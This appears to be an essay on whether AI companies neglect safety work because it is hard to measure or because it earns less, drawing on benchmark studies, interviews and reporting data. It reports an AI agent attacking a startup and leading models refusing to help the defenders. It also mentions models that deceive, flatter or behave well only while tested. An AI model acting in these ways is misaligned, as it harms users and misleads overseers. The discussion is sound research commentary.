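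A better version of the commercial explanation is that companies do the safety work that someone will pay for or penalise them for neglecting. TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests judging research on catastrophic risk partly by whether outside forces such as the market or the government already reward it enough. By that standard, companies need little encouragement to train models to follow instructions, but they may need much more to investigate whether a model hides its intentions, especially if it hides them well enough to keep customers happy. Profitable safety work can even make this problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training a model too hard for human approval can make it deceptive or flattering.

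Safety measures can also drive customers away. *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (CNA, 2026) describes an AI agent's attack on Hugging Face, a New York startup. Leading American models refused to help analyse the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the startup used a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The refusal was an obvious failure by particular products, and the customer switched quickly, while any attacks that the same safeguards had prevented did not appear in anyone's sales figures. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted users, so losing a customer can also push a company to make its safeguards more precise.

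### Telling the explanations apart

Capability work is usually both easier to score and easier to sell. To tell which advantage draws companies and funders to it, it helps to look at work that has only one of them, or at cases where only one changes.

| What to look at | If measurement drives effort | If profit and competition drive effort |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable qualities that are hard to score | Companies neglect them | Companies work on them anyway |
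| Safety topics that are easy to score | They grow fastest, even if nobody will pay for the results | They languish unless they are profitable |
| A new, trusted safety metric | Effort moves towards whatever it rewards | Little changes unless customers or regulators act on the results |
| New liability, new regulation or a public incident | Little changes until someone can score the relevant safety work | Effort moves towards work that reduces the new cost |

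The predictions about profitable qualities are the hardest to test, because revenue is itself a number. A company without a benchmark for how pleasant its chatbot is to use can still count subscription renewals. Incidents are also hard to interpret, because they make neglecting safety more expensive but also give people something to count, and regulators may respond by demanding new tests. A cleaner test would be a law that increased a company's liability without requiring any new measurement, or a respected safety benchmark that no customer or regulator had asked for.

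Several familiar observations, including the larger spending on capability work, fit both the measurability explanation and the profit and competition explanation. The success of reinforcement learning from human feedback also fits both, since raters' preferences provide a quick score and customers pay for the result.

OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is also ambiguous. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), it came two weeks after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best software in several respects. In a code red, OpenAI's leaders tell staff to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on a single goal. Google's better results could have prompted this by making OpenAI look bad or by threatening its sales. The goals slightly favour the commercial explanation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares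 ‘code red’* (2025) lists them as response speed, reliability and personalisation. OpenAI put effort into personalisation even though how well a chatbot adapts to its user, unlike speed, is not easy to score.

The testing of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, is weak evidence for the same conclusion. The Sun Journal reported that testers squeezed the safety evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The company already had a procedure for assessing the risks, so a lack of tests cannot explain the hurry. The slowness of the tests might explain it, since the company would have had no reason to cut them short if it could have finished them overnight. Employees also expected the model to pass, which made the delay look less worthwhile.

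Measurement can intensify competition. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a theoretical paper, shows that companies may compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability, but may cut corners on safety to win if they learn they are close. Public benchmarks provide this information. If two companies see that their scores are two points apart and both shorten their safety testing, they are responding to competition, but they might not have done so without the scores.

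## The case that better safety measures would correct the pattern

If public scores make companies compete harder on capability, they might do the same for safety. People who think safety work loses out mainly because it lacks scores therefore hope to correct the pattern by creating safety benchmarks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists the shortage of such benchmarks as a source of risk, because a model can excel at programming or mathematics tests while its harmful behaviour goes unnoticed.

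### What a good score could change

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, also advocates safety benchmarks. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a good benchmark makes a research goal concrete and draws many people to it. They advise researchers to choose problems that are important, neglected and tractable, and they consider a problem more tractable if it has a benchmark on which people are making progress. A researcher who takes this advice may move to a problem once someone builds a benchmark for it, even without a financial incentive.

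Suppose someone built a test of whether models hide their mistakes, and it took an afternoon to run. A graduate student with no contacts at an AI company could try an idea and compare her result with everyone else's. She could show that result to a hiring manager who knew nothing about deception. A company team could work on the problem by trial and error, as engineers already do with capability benchmarks.

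People who build safety tests might gain less from them than researchers who score well on them. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 studies of the weaknesses of benchmarks. Some criticize AI research for making publication depend almost entirely on numbers, which would help a safety researcher with a high score. Others find that the field gives low status to work on datasets and prefers to reward people who develop models. Better safety measures therefore depend on work that the field rewards poorly.

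Companies might also compete on safety scores. The AI developer Anthropic has promoted this idea, known as a "race to the top". If one company published a good result, customers and job applicants would ask its rivals for theirs, and the rivals would spend money to catch up. Companies already spend money to improve their capability scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to do well on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark.

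A race of this kind requires companies to differ in safety for reasons other than capability, and some evidence suggests they do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models from seven developers after adjusting for their results on two knowledge tests. Differences between developers still accounted for about a third of the variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and more than half of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The analysis was exploratory, included only a few models per developer, and cannot show what the safer developers did differently.

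The commercial explanation may also account for the shortage of good safety scores, if companies measured capability first because they could sell it. Eriksson and colleagues report that many benchmarks come from industry and concentrate on tasks with high economic value. But researchers have since built many safety benchmarks, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them. It now matters whether these benchmarks measure safety well enough to deserve the effort they might attract.

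### Safety scores that rise with capability

The main objection is that a model's safety score may improve simply because the model has become more capable. Rewarding that score would then send more effort to capability work labelled as safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this is. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among its authors, so the evidence comes from people who want safety benchmarks to work.

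The researchers collected results for 27 base models, trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. They used 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more.

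They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce each row to a single number:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a rescaled benchmark result and each w is a weight. The method fixes the overall size of the weights and uses the combination that spreads the models' scores out most. Models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the combined score captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results and 78.3 per cent in the base models'. Among the chat models, the large Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

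Finally, the researchers compared the capability score with each safety benchmark, reversing the scores on any benchmark where a high score meant danger. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similar two rankings of the same models are. Identical rankings give 100 per cent, unrelated rankings give about 0, and opposite rankings give −100 per cent.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions, shows what a high correlation means. Imagine five models, A to E, in order from most to least capable, and suppose their order on TruthfulQA is B, A, C, E, D. Four models are one place away from their capability rank and one has not moved. The squared differences add up to 4, and the formula for five models gives:

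1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8, or 80 per cent

The real correlation for the chat models was 81.2 per cent, so someone who knew only how capable each model was could have predicted the truthfulness ranking about as well as in this example.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Several safety benchmarks exceeded that, as these results for chat models show:

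| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| ANLI | Coping with deliberately tricky text | 81.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 78.7 |
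| GPQA | Graduate-level science; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 77.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3 |
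| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability. The scores' correlations with the computing power used in training were similar, at 83.1 per cent for TruthfulQA. A company could therefore expect to score better on such a benchmark just by training a larger model.

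How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as what it tests. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70 per cent confidence, 70 per cent of them are right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time but always gives 100 per cent confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.10. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

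Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing can happen because companies want to look responsible, researchers describe capability projects as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, and people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety. These explanations are plausible, but the paper does not count how often each occurs. As an example, it cites Google DeepMind, which reported better results on the unambiguous BBQ questions as a safety gain, although the benchmark's creators had included those questions only for comparison. Scores on those questions had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability.

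A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure safety, because more capable models may really be less likely to spread misconceptions. But in that case the problem will shrink as companies pursue capability for other reasons, and an extra reward for the score adds little. The study also left out areas without well-established benchmarks, such as research into how models work internally, so it provides the least evidence about the safety work that is hardest to measure.

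The correlations are uncertain because they come from only 26 chat models. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 81 per cent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 60 to 91 per cent, and the true correlation for human-written jailbreaks, measured at −31.4 per cent, could easily be zero. The models also date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's.

### Later checks

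The closest thing to a replication partly confirms the result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that could not distinguish between the models or had formatting problems. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks in their own category. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability benchmarks was negative. The overall findings held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so they do not depend on the older models.

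The findings on bias partly disagree. Ren and colleagues had found mostly low correlations for bias benchmarks, but Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score on one of them, BBQ, had more in common with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Part of the reason for the disagreement may be that BBQ produces several different scores. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly.

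They also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports contradictory rankings among tests for agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks. Such disagreement is a problem for a race to the top, because no company has to improve if each can find a benchmark on which it leads.

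In Wang and colleagues' results for 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. It had the worst score for recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, in which a model judges records of what other agents did. Both scores could be accurate, since the benchmarks test different things. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may score well partly because it is incompetent.

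R-Judge's main score, F1, is also flawed because a program can outscore some real models without reading the records. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that labels every record unsafe catches all the unsafe ones, and 52.7 per cent of its labels are correct because that is the share of unsafe records in the set. It scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

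The same study shows that results from small samples can be unreliable. R-Judge's score for recognising harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU in the first nine models, but only 0.16 with 20 models. Wang and colleagues are independent researchers who ran each model once per benchmark, and they call all their analyses exploratory. But their calculation about the "unsafe" program does not depend on the sample, and anyone can check it.

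### The streetlight effect

The multitask problem can also arise within a safety team, because a safety score that is independent of capability can still draw researchers to the wrong part of safety work. Suppose a company has ten safety researchers, five studying harmful requests and five studying deception. A respected benchmark for refusing harmful requests then appears. The company hires three more people to work on it, and four of the deception researchers join them. The safety staff has grown to thirteen, but only one person still studies deception.

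The review by Yu and colleagues is the closest thing to evidence that this happens. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81 per cent) tested for known problems in predetermined ways, such as with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new examples of problems that researchers already expected. Five covered failures that were familiar elsewhere in machine learning but rarely tested for by safety researchers, and two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most benchmarks (68 per cent) used single exchanges, although people often hold long conversations with AI systems. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity.

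This pattern fits the streetlight effect but does not establish it. Known problems may be the most harmful ones, and nobody can write a fixed test for a danger nobody has imagined. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and say the exact counts are only indicative. To show that scores draw researchers away from other topics, someone would have to track what those researchers worked on before and after a benchmark appeared.

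The review makes ten recommendations. To widen coverage, benchmark designers should state which risks they leave out, search beyond prepared prompts, and include known failures such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. To estimate risk, they should consider how often people make each kind of request, justify their severity ratings, and report uncertainty. They should also define the harm and say whose values the definition reflects, record the exact versions of models and tests, draw on real use, and revise the benchmark with the people affected.

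Adjusting for how often people make each kind of request can change how a model's failure rates compare. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8 per cent) and hate or toxicity (95.1 per cent). But hateful or toxic requests were almost three times as common as self-harm requests in a large collection of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives about one failure in 91,000 queries for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate or toxicity. The rarer failure could still be more serious, so severity needs its own estimate.

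An adjusted score can also measure something other than what a customer wants to know. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers about suicide attempts in 12.5 per cent of cases. But they estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol to be about 14 times as great, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A regulator deciding where to look first needs that estimate, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two models.

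Turning a score into money may also show a company that it has little reason to act. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures in GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform:

0.6% failures × 1% of queries × 0.2% leading to legal action × 3.6 million queries × $31,591

The result is about $14,000 a year. They stress that this is only a rough illustration, and that the figure could be a hundred to a thousand times higher for a large platform or if damages were severe. Even then, a large developer might decide to pay, in which case the score would have made the harm visible without making prevention profitable, as the commercial explanation predicts.

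### Scoring safety relative to capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipated the problem of safetywashing two years before Ren and colleagues measured it. They advise researchers to report a method's effects on both safety and general capability. The aim is to improve the balance between the two, preferably with little or no effect on capability.

In a hypothetical example, each extra point of capability usually brings one extra point of safety. A company trains a larger model that gains five points of capability and six of safety. Its rival finds a training method that adds four points of safety and none of capability. The larger model gains more on the raw safety score, but its extra capability would predict five of those six points. Subtracting them leaves a gain of one point, compared with four from the rival's method.

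Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, in which a model recognises inputs unlike those it learned from. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, but some methods improve it without changing accuracy much. They also disagree with researchers who say they need to build more capable models to study future dangers, because plenty of other people are already building such models and safety researchers can use the results.

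The advice is hard to enforce. Ren and colleagues report that early research on image models' resistance to distorted pictures used measures that adjusted for capability, but later work gradually moved away from them. They therefore recommend building the adjustment into the scoring rule, as calibration error does, and reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

A safety score that is independent of capability may still fail to measure safety, as a score based on coin tosses would. Removing the effect of capability also makes a score less attractive to companies. A developer can get a better TruthfulQA result to advertise just by training a larger model, but it would have to do separate safety work to improve an adjusted score. Companies therefore have the least commercial reason to adopt the scores that would do most to redirect effort, so pressure to use them may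 have to come from customers, grantmakers or governments.

### Hidden and changing tests

Keeping a test secret and replacing its questions regularly makes it harder to cheat. Eriksson and colleagues describe a study that tested GPT-4 on programming problems from the website Codeforces. The model could regularly solve easy problems published before 5 September 2021, but none published after that date, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. In another study they cite, only nine of 30 models came with a report on whether test questions had appeared in the training data. Safety tests are open to the same problem, which will get worse if AI systems start searching for ways to raise the scores.

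Outsiders cannot check a hidden test for flaws like the one in R-Judge, so they have to trust whoever runs it. Changing the questions makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, unless the organisers run both versions on some of the same models. Neither hiding nor changing the questions helps with safetywashing or the streetlight effect. More capable models would still score higher on a secret set of questions about popular misconceptions, and a new list of harmful requests every month would still not measure deception.

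### What a useful safety score needs

To redirect effort at all, a score has to be cheap, quick and precise enough for researchers to use every day, and someone who controls money, jobs or market access has to act on it. To avoid misleading them, it must also meet several stricter conditions:

- It rises only when safety improves by more than the gain in capability would predict.
- A useless strategy, such as refusing everything or failing at every task, scores badly.
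- It agrees with independent tests of the same behaviour and, where possible, with what happens in real use.
- Someone other than the developer runs it and renews the questions.
- Its designers say which dangers it leaves out, and funders keep paying for work on those dangers.

The cheapest and quickest safety tests use fixed questions, single exchanges and automatic marking, which make a benchmark easy to memorise and unlike real use. Scores from these tests are the most able to influence where staff and money go, but they are also likely to be among the least trustworthy, at least until someone pays for better tests.

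Resistance to jailbreaks comes closest to meeting the conditions. Researchers can test it automatically and generate new attacks as old ones stop working, and Ren and colleagues found no sign that it improves with capability. Wang and colleagues found that scores on AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for knowledge, though with wide uncertainty. A model could still score well by refusing everything, so the test should be paired with a measure that penalises refusing harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models that did better on one measure tended to do worse on the other, so a company would have to make real progress to improve both.

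Deception is much further from having such a score. The sycophancy benchmark covers a small part of it, but a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, and nobody has a reliable record of successful deceptions to check the results against. Better measures could therefore correct the neglect of some safety work fairly soon, but funders and managers would have to keep supporting people working on deception whose progress they cannot yet score.

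## Whether safety staff lose out because their results are hard to count

If people move to capability work because its results are easy to count, we would expect people whose results are hard to count to get weaker performance reviews, wait longer for promotion, or leave. No published study appears to compare the promotion rates of capability and safety staff at AI companies. The closest evidence comes from interviews with people who do "responsible AI" work at technology companies, such as checking whether a hiring program treats men and women equally.

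### What ethics staff said about their careers

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Most interviewees said one of their biggest problems was the lack of metrics that captured the effect of their work. Some said performance reviews left this work out, and the most common account was that employers judged people on work that brought in revenue.

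Eleven of the 26 interviewees did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. This may not be because the work is hard to measure. An engineer whose job is to improve a search engine might get no credit for volunteer work, even if its results were easy to count, because her manager never asked her to do it.

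For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees described teams rushing to meet launch dates and improve "North Star" metrics, the headline figures a company uses to judge its progress. The paper concludes that employees risk their promotions if they delay a launch to look into an ethical concern. This conclusion rests on interviews, not on promotion records.

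The same interviewees complained of constant reorganisations. One intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues stress the knowledge and working relationships that people lose, but reorganisations could also hurt the careers of people whose results are hard to count, because a new manager can look up an employee's sales figures but has not seen her talk a team out of a bad idea.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs in several countries. Product managers help decide what a team builds and when it goes to customers. One interviewee said that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff". This remark fits the commercial explanation as well as the measurement one, because a launch is easy to count but is also how a company makes money.

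In the survey, 37 per cent named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77 per cent said it was unclear what counted as responsible. A company cannot measure responsibility until it has decided what the word means, so a better measuring tool would not have been enough for many of these people.

### Three complaints that sound alike

Suppose an ethics specialist asks a product manager to delay a launch by two weeks so that her team can fix an unfair hiring program. He might refuse because she cannot show how much harm the delay would prevent. He might accept her estimate that the program will wrongly reject 400 qualified applicants a month, but refuse because the delay would cost $2 million. Or he might ignore her because no rule allows her to stop a launch. In all three cases she could tell an interviewer that her company does not value her work, but only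 the first case directly supports the claim that safety staff lose out because their results are hard to count.

Interviewees did describe refusals of that kind. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had looked for evidence that slowing activity on a platform would prevent real-world harm. The company wanted proof that it would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by slowing activity, and he never saw anyone find such proof. His complaint is about revenue as well as measurement, because even a precise count of the people harmed would not have met the company's demand for a financial answer.

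Another of their interviewees recalled being told that everything would change if the chief executive made an ethics measure one of the North Star metrics. This is the clearest support in the interviews for the idea that a number would redirect effort, but it also shows how much that effect would depend on the chief executive's authority.

The complaint about money is widespread. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in the industry, published up to August 2025. More than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Leaders resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch, and some staff said colleagues avoided it in favour of better-resourced projects. Efforts to make AI systems explain their decisions gained support when customers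 visibly wanted them, as the commercial explanation predicts.

Lack of authority comes up almost as often. Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that they needed the power to require changes before a launch, and one left his company partly because he expected to be the one who had to tell teams to stop. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, reports that 25 per cent of those who had seen ethical issues in their software felt they could rarely or never intervene. About 61 per cent felt that others valued their opinions on such issues, so some of them lacked power rather than respect.

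The survey by Smith and colleagues also suggests that authority matters. After adjustment for company size and industry, respondents who said their leaders were committed to responsible AI had roughly two to four times the odds of adopting each of eight practices, such as testing for bias. Clear incentives had a statistically significant association with six of the eight. But each respondent described both the company and their own conduct at a single point in time, and companies with committed leaders may also hire people who would have adopted these practices anyway.

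Making the work easier to see could harm some people who do it. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) cites research in which engineers held back from raising ethical concerns because they feared for their income or immigration status, or felt unsafe at work. It suggests that such people may sometimes be better able to continue their work if it does not become more visible. Although a score would help an employee whose manager wants to reward her but lacks evidence, it could expose one whose manager wants her to stop.

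The best evidence that measuring work changes behaviour comes from documentation. In their review, Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies made good documentation of their AI systems a performance indicator for some employees, which gave them a reason to keep doing it even though it was laborious. Before that, people had mostly documented their systems on their own initiative. This fits the view that measurement steers effort, though other studies in the review warn that documentation can become a formality.

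### From product companies to AI laboratories

Most of these interviewees worked on fairness, privacy or explanation in companies that sell products. Few, if any, studied whether an advanced model deceives its developers. Rakova and colleagues excluded people whose jobs were purely research, which would rule out many safety researchers at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher there may never have to ask a product manager for a delay, and can often earn a reputation outside the company by publishing papers.

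The interviews are also old for such a fast-changing industry. Rakova and colleagues conducted theirs in 2019, and Ali and colleagues did their fieldwork around 2022. Deng and colleagues find that companies have since created more dedicated responsible AI jobs and made the work more routine, so the problems described in the early interviews may be less severe today.

The choice of interviewees may bias the results in either direction. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may have been the most afraid to. None of these studies interviewed a matched group of capability engineers, who might also have said that reviewers overlooked their best work.

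It is also unclear whether AI laboratories base promotions on measured results. They do not appear to publish their promotion criteria or to have announced bonuses tied to safety goals. *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) gives an older example from another large technology company, where committees decided promotions after reading the candidate's own review, reviews by colleagues and an appraisal by the manager. Under such a system, a respected memo on deception could earn its writer a promotion without any score, but not if the committee still saw a memo as a smaller achievement than a ten-point gain on a benchmark.

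### Pay and standing

Some safety researchers at AI companies are very well paid. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* describes an OpenAI advertisement for a Head of Preparedness, a senior post concerned with AI risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. According to Gülen (2025), OpenAI announced a special award in August 2025 for which about a third of its workforce was eligible, including safety, applied engineering and scaling teams. The amounts varied, so safety staff may have received less than their colleagues.

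NDTV Profit also reports that Meta offered senior staff at rival laboratories far more than the Head of Preparedness salary: hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases up to $1 billion. The comparison is unfair, though, because that salary is an advertised wage and Meta's offers were exceptional packages for particular people. A fair comparison would need the pay of safety and capability researchers with similar experience at the same company.

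Safety staff who own shares in their company gain financially when it succeeds. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reports that figure for a workforce of about 4,000. If the company's value fell by a tenth, an employee holding $1.5 million of its shares would lose $150,000. She might hesitate to recommend a costly delay, although she would also lose money if an unsafe release caused a scandal. This pressure comes from the company's commercial value, so it would remain even if safety were easy to measure.

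Safety researchers can also gain from competition between employers. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 for what Fortune (2024) called basically the same job at Anthropic. Fortune took his move and other resignations from OpenAI over safety as a sign that a commitment to safety might help companies recruit. A researcher whom a rival wants to hire can bargain for better pay without a benchmark result. But this mostly helps people who are already well known, and a junior researcher with a careful memo but no reputation has much less to bargain with.

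Safety researchers at AI laboratories may be in a very different position from responsible AI teams at ordinary product companies. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at big technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Some safety researchers at AI laboratories are widely known in their field. Their reputations depend on the judgement of other researchers, who can recognise work that no benchmark measures but may also favour work that merely looks impressive.

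OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The following week, they objected to the way the company had fired them in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to its safety oversight bodies. They believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, according to Huo (2026) in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

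Neither side said that the three had failed to produce results. If the three are right, the problem was the freedom to disagree, and if OpenAI is right, the case is weak evidence about how the company rewards safety work. OpenAI had earlier given them important work, which counts somewhat against the claim about measurability. Wang had helped lead a safety programme, and Korbak had helped write the company's safety strategy. However, some of their work was measurable. Korbak had looked for the cause of a drop in how well people could monitor a model's written reasoning, and someone must have measured that drop.

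*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitments to let employees report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. Such promises may save a researcher's job, but they give her manager no new reason to promote her. Former OpenAI staff have complained that safety teams did not get the computing power they had been promised. This complaint isn't about promotion either, but a researcher without enough computing power will have fewer results to put in her performance review.

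### What promotion records could show

Companies could test the promotion claim with their own personnel records. Besides comparing safety staff with capability staff, they should separate people whose work has an accepted benchmark from people whose work does not. With invented figures, these are the shares of researchers promoted within three years that each explanation would lead one to expect if it were the whole story:

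| Kind of work | If measurability decides (per cent) | If commercial value decides (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work with a benchmark | 40 | 40 |
| Capability work without a benchmark | 25 | 40 |
| Safety work with a benchmark | 40 | 25 |
| Safety work without a benchmark | 25 | 25 |

Both explanations predict that benchmarked capability work does better than unbenchmarked safety work, which is the comparison people usually have in mind. They differ on the two middle rows. Researchers would have to exclude safety work that customers pay for, such as training models to follow instructions, because the commercial explanation doesn't predict a low figure for that work.

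A study would need about 150 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between promotion rates of 40 and 25 per cent. A single company may not have that many people doing safety work without a benchmark, so several companies might have to pool their records. The study would also have to count people who left, because if frustrated researchers resign, the promotion rate among those who remain will be misleadingly high.

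People who choose work without a benchmark may also care less about promotion. A study could account for this by following the same researchers before and after a respected benchmark for their topic appears. If their performance reviews improve while those of similar colleagues do not, measurement is probably the reason. Outsiders could try a rougher version with public career profiles, but OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their researchers "member of technical staff" whatever their seniority, so a promotion may not show up in those profiles.

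## What developers publicise and what researchers publish

Product launches and research papers are public, unlike personnel records. If measurability steers publicity, companies should report capability scores far more often than safety scores. If it steers research, safety papers should be scarce, and most of them should be on the topics that are easiest to score.

### Fifty-eight empty cells

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the most direct comparison of what developers report. For seven leading models, it lists which of nine capability benchmarks and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks each developer had published results for. The "responsible AI" category includes fairness and factual accuracy as well as safety.

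| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers filled 36 of the 63 capability cells (57 per cent) and five of the 63 responsible AI cells (8 per cent). Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with results on more than two of the responsible AI tests, and four of the seven models have none.

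AI News (2026) overstated the contrast. It wrote that developers report capability benchmarks "consistently", although 27 of the 63 capability cells are also empty and only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have nearly full columns. It also wrote that the gap between what models can do and how rigorously anyone tests them for harm had "widened". Stanford HAI writes that the gap in reporting "persists" from its two previous editions, but adds that responsible AI benchmarking is not keeping up with advances in AI, which may be what AI News meant.

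The choice of tests also affects the result. In the capability table, the compilers put variants of a test in the same row, so a score on MMLU, MMLU-Pro or MMMLU earns a tick. They seem to have been stricter in the other table. Google's announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, gives a score of 72.1 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, a version of the factual-accuracy test SimpleQA, but Gemini 3 has no tick for SimpleQA. The responsible AI tests for which Stanford HAI gives dates are from 2021 and 2024, so a developer that had moved on to newer safety tests would get no ticks for them.

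Even so, a stricter or looser count would not close a gap of 36 to five. The gap is a problem for the measurability explanation because several of the missing results would be cheap to produce. WMDP, the test of weapons knowledge, is multiple-choice like MMLU. A developer that can run MMLU overnight can do the same with WMDP, so cost and speed cannot explain why so few companies report it.

That leaves two explanations. Perhaps nobody accepts these scores as evidence of safety, in which case safety still can't be measured in a way that is useful for publicity. Or perhaps companies see no advantage in publishing them. A high WMDP score counts against a model, and a customer choosing a programming assistant is unlikely to ask for a low one.

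### What the system cards contain

Stanford HAI points out that a company with an empty cell may still have done safety testing. Developers report most of their safety tests in a system card, which describes their tests of a model at release. Some companies call it a model card.

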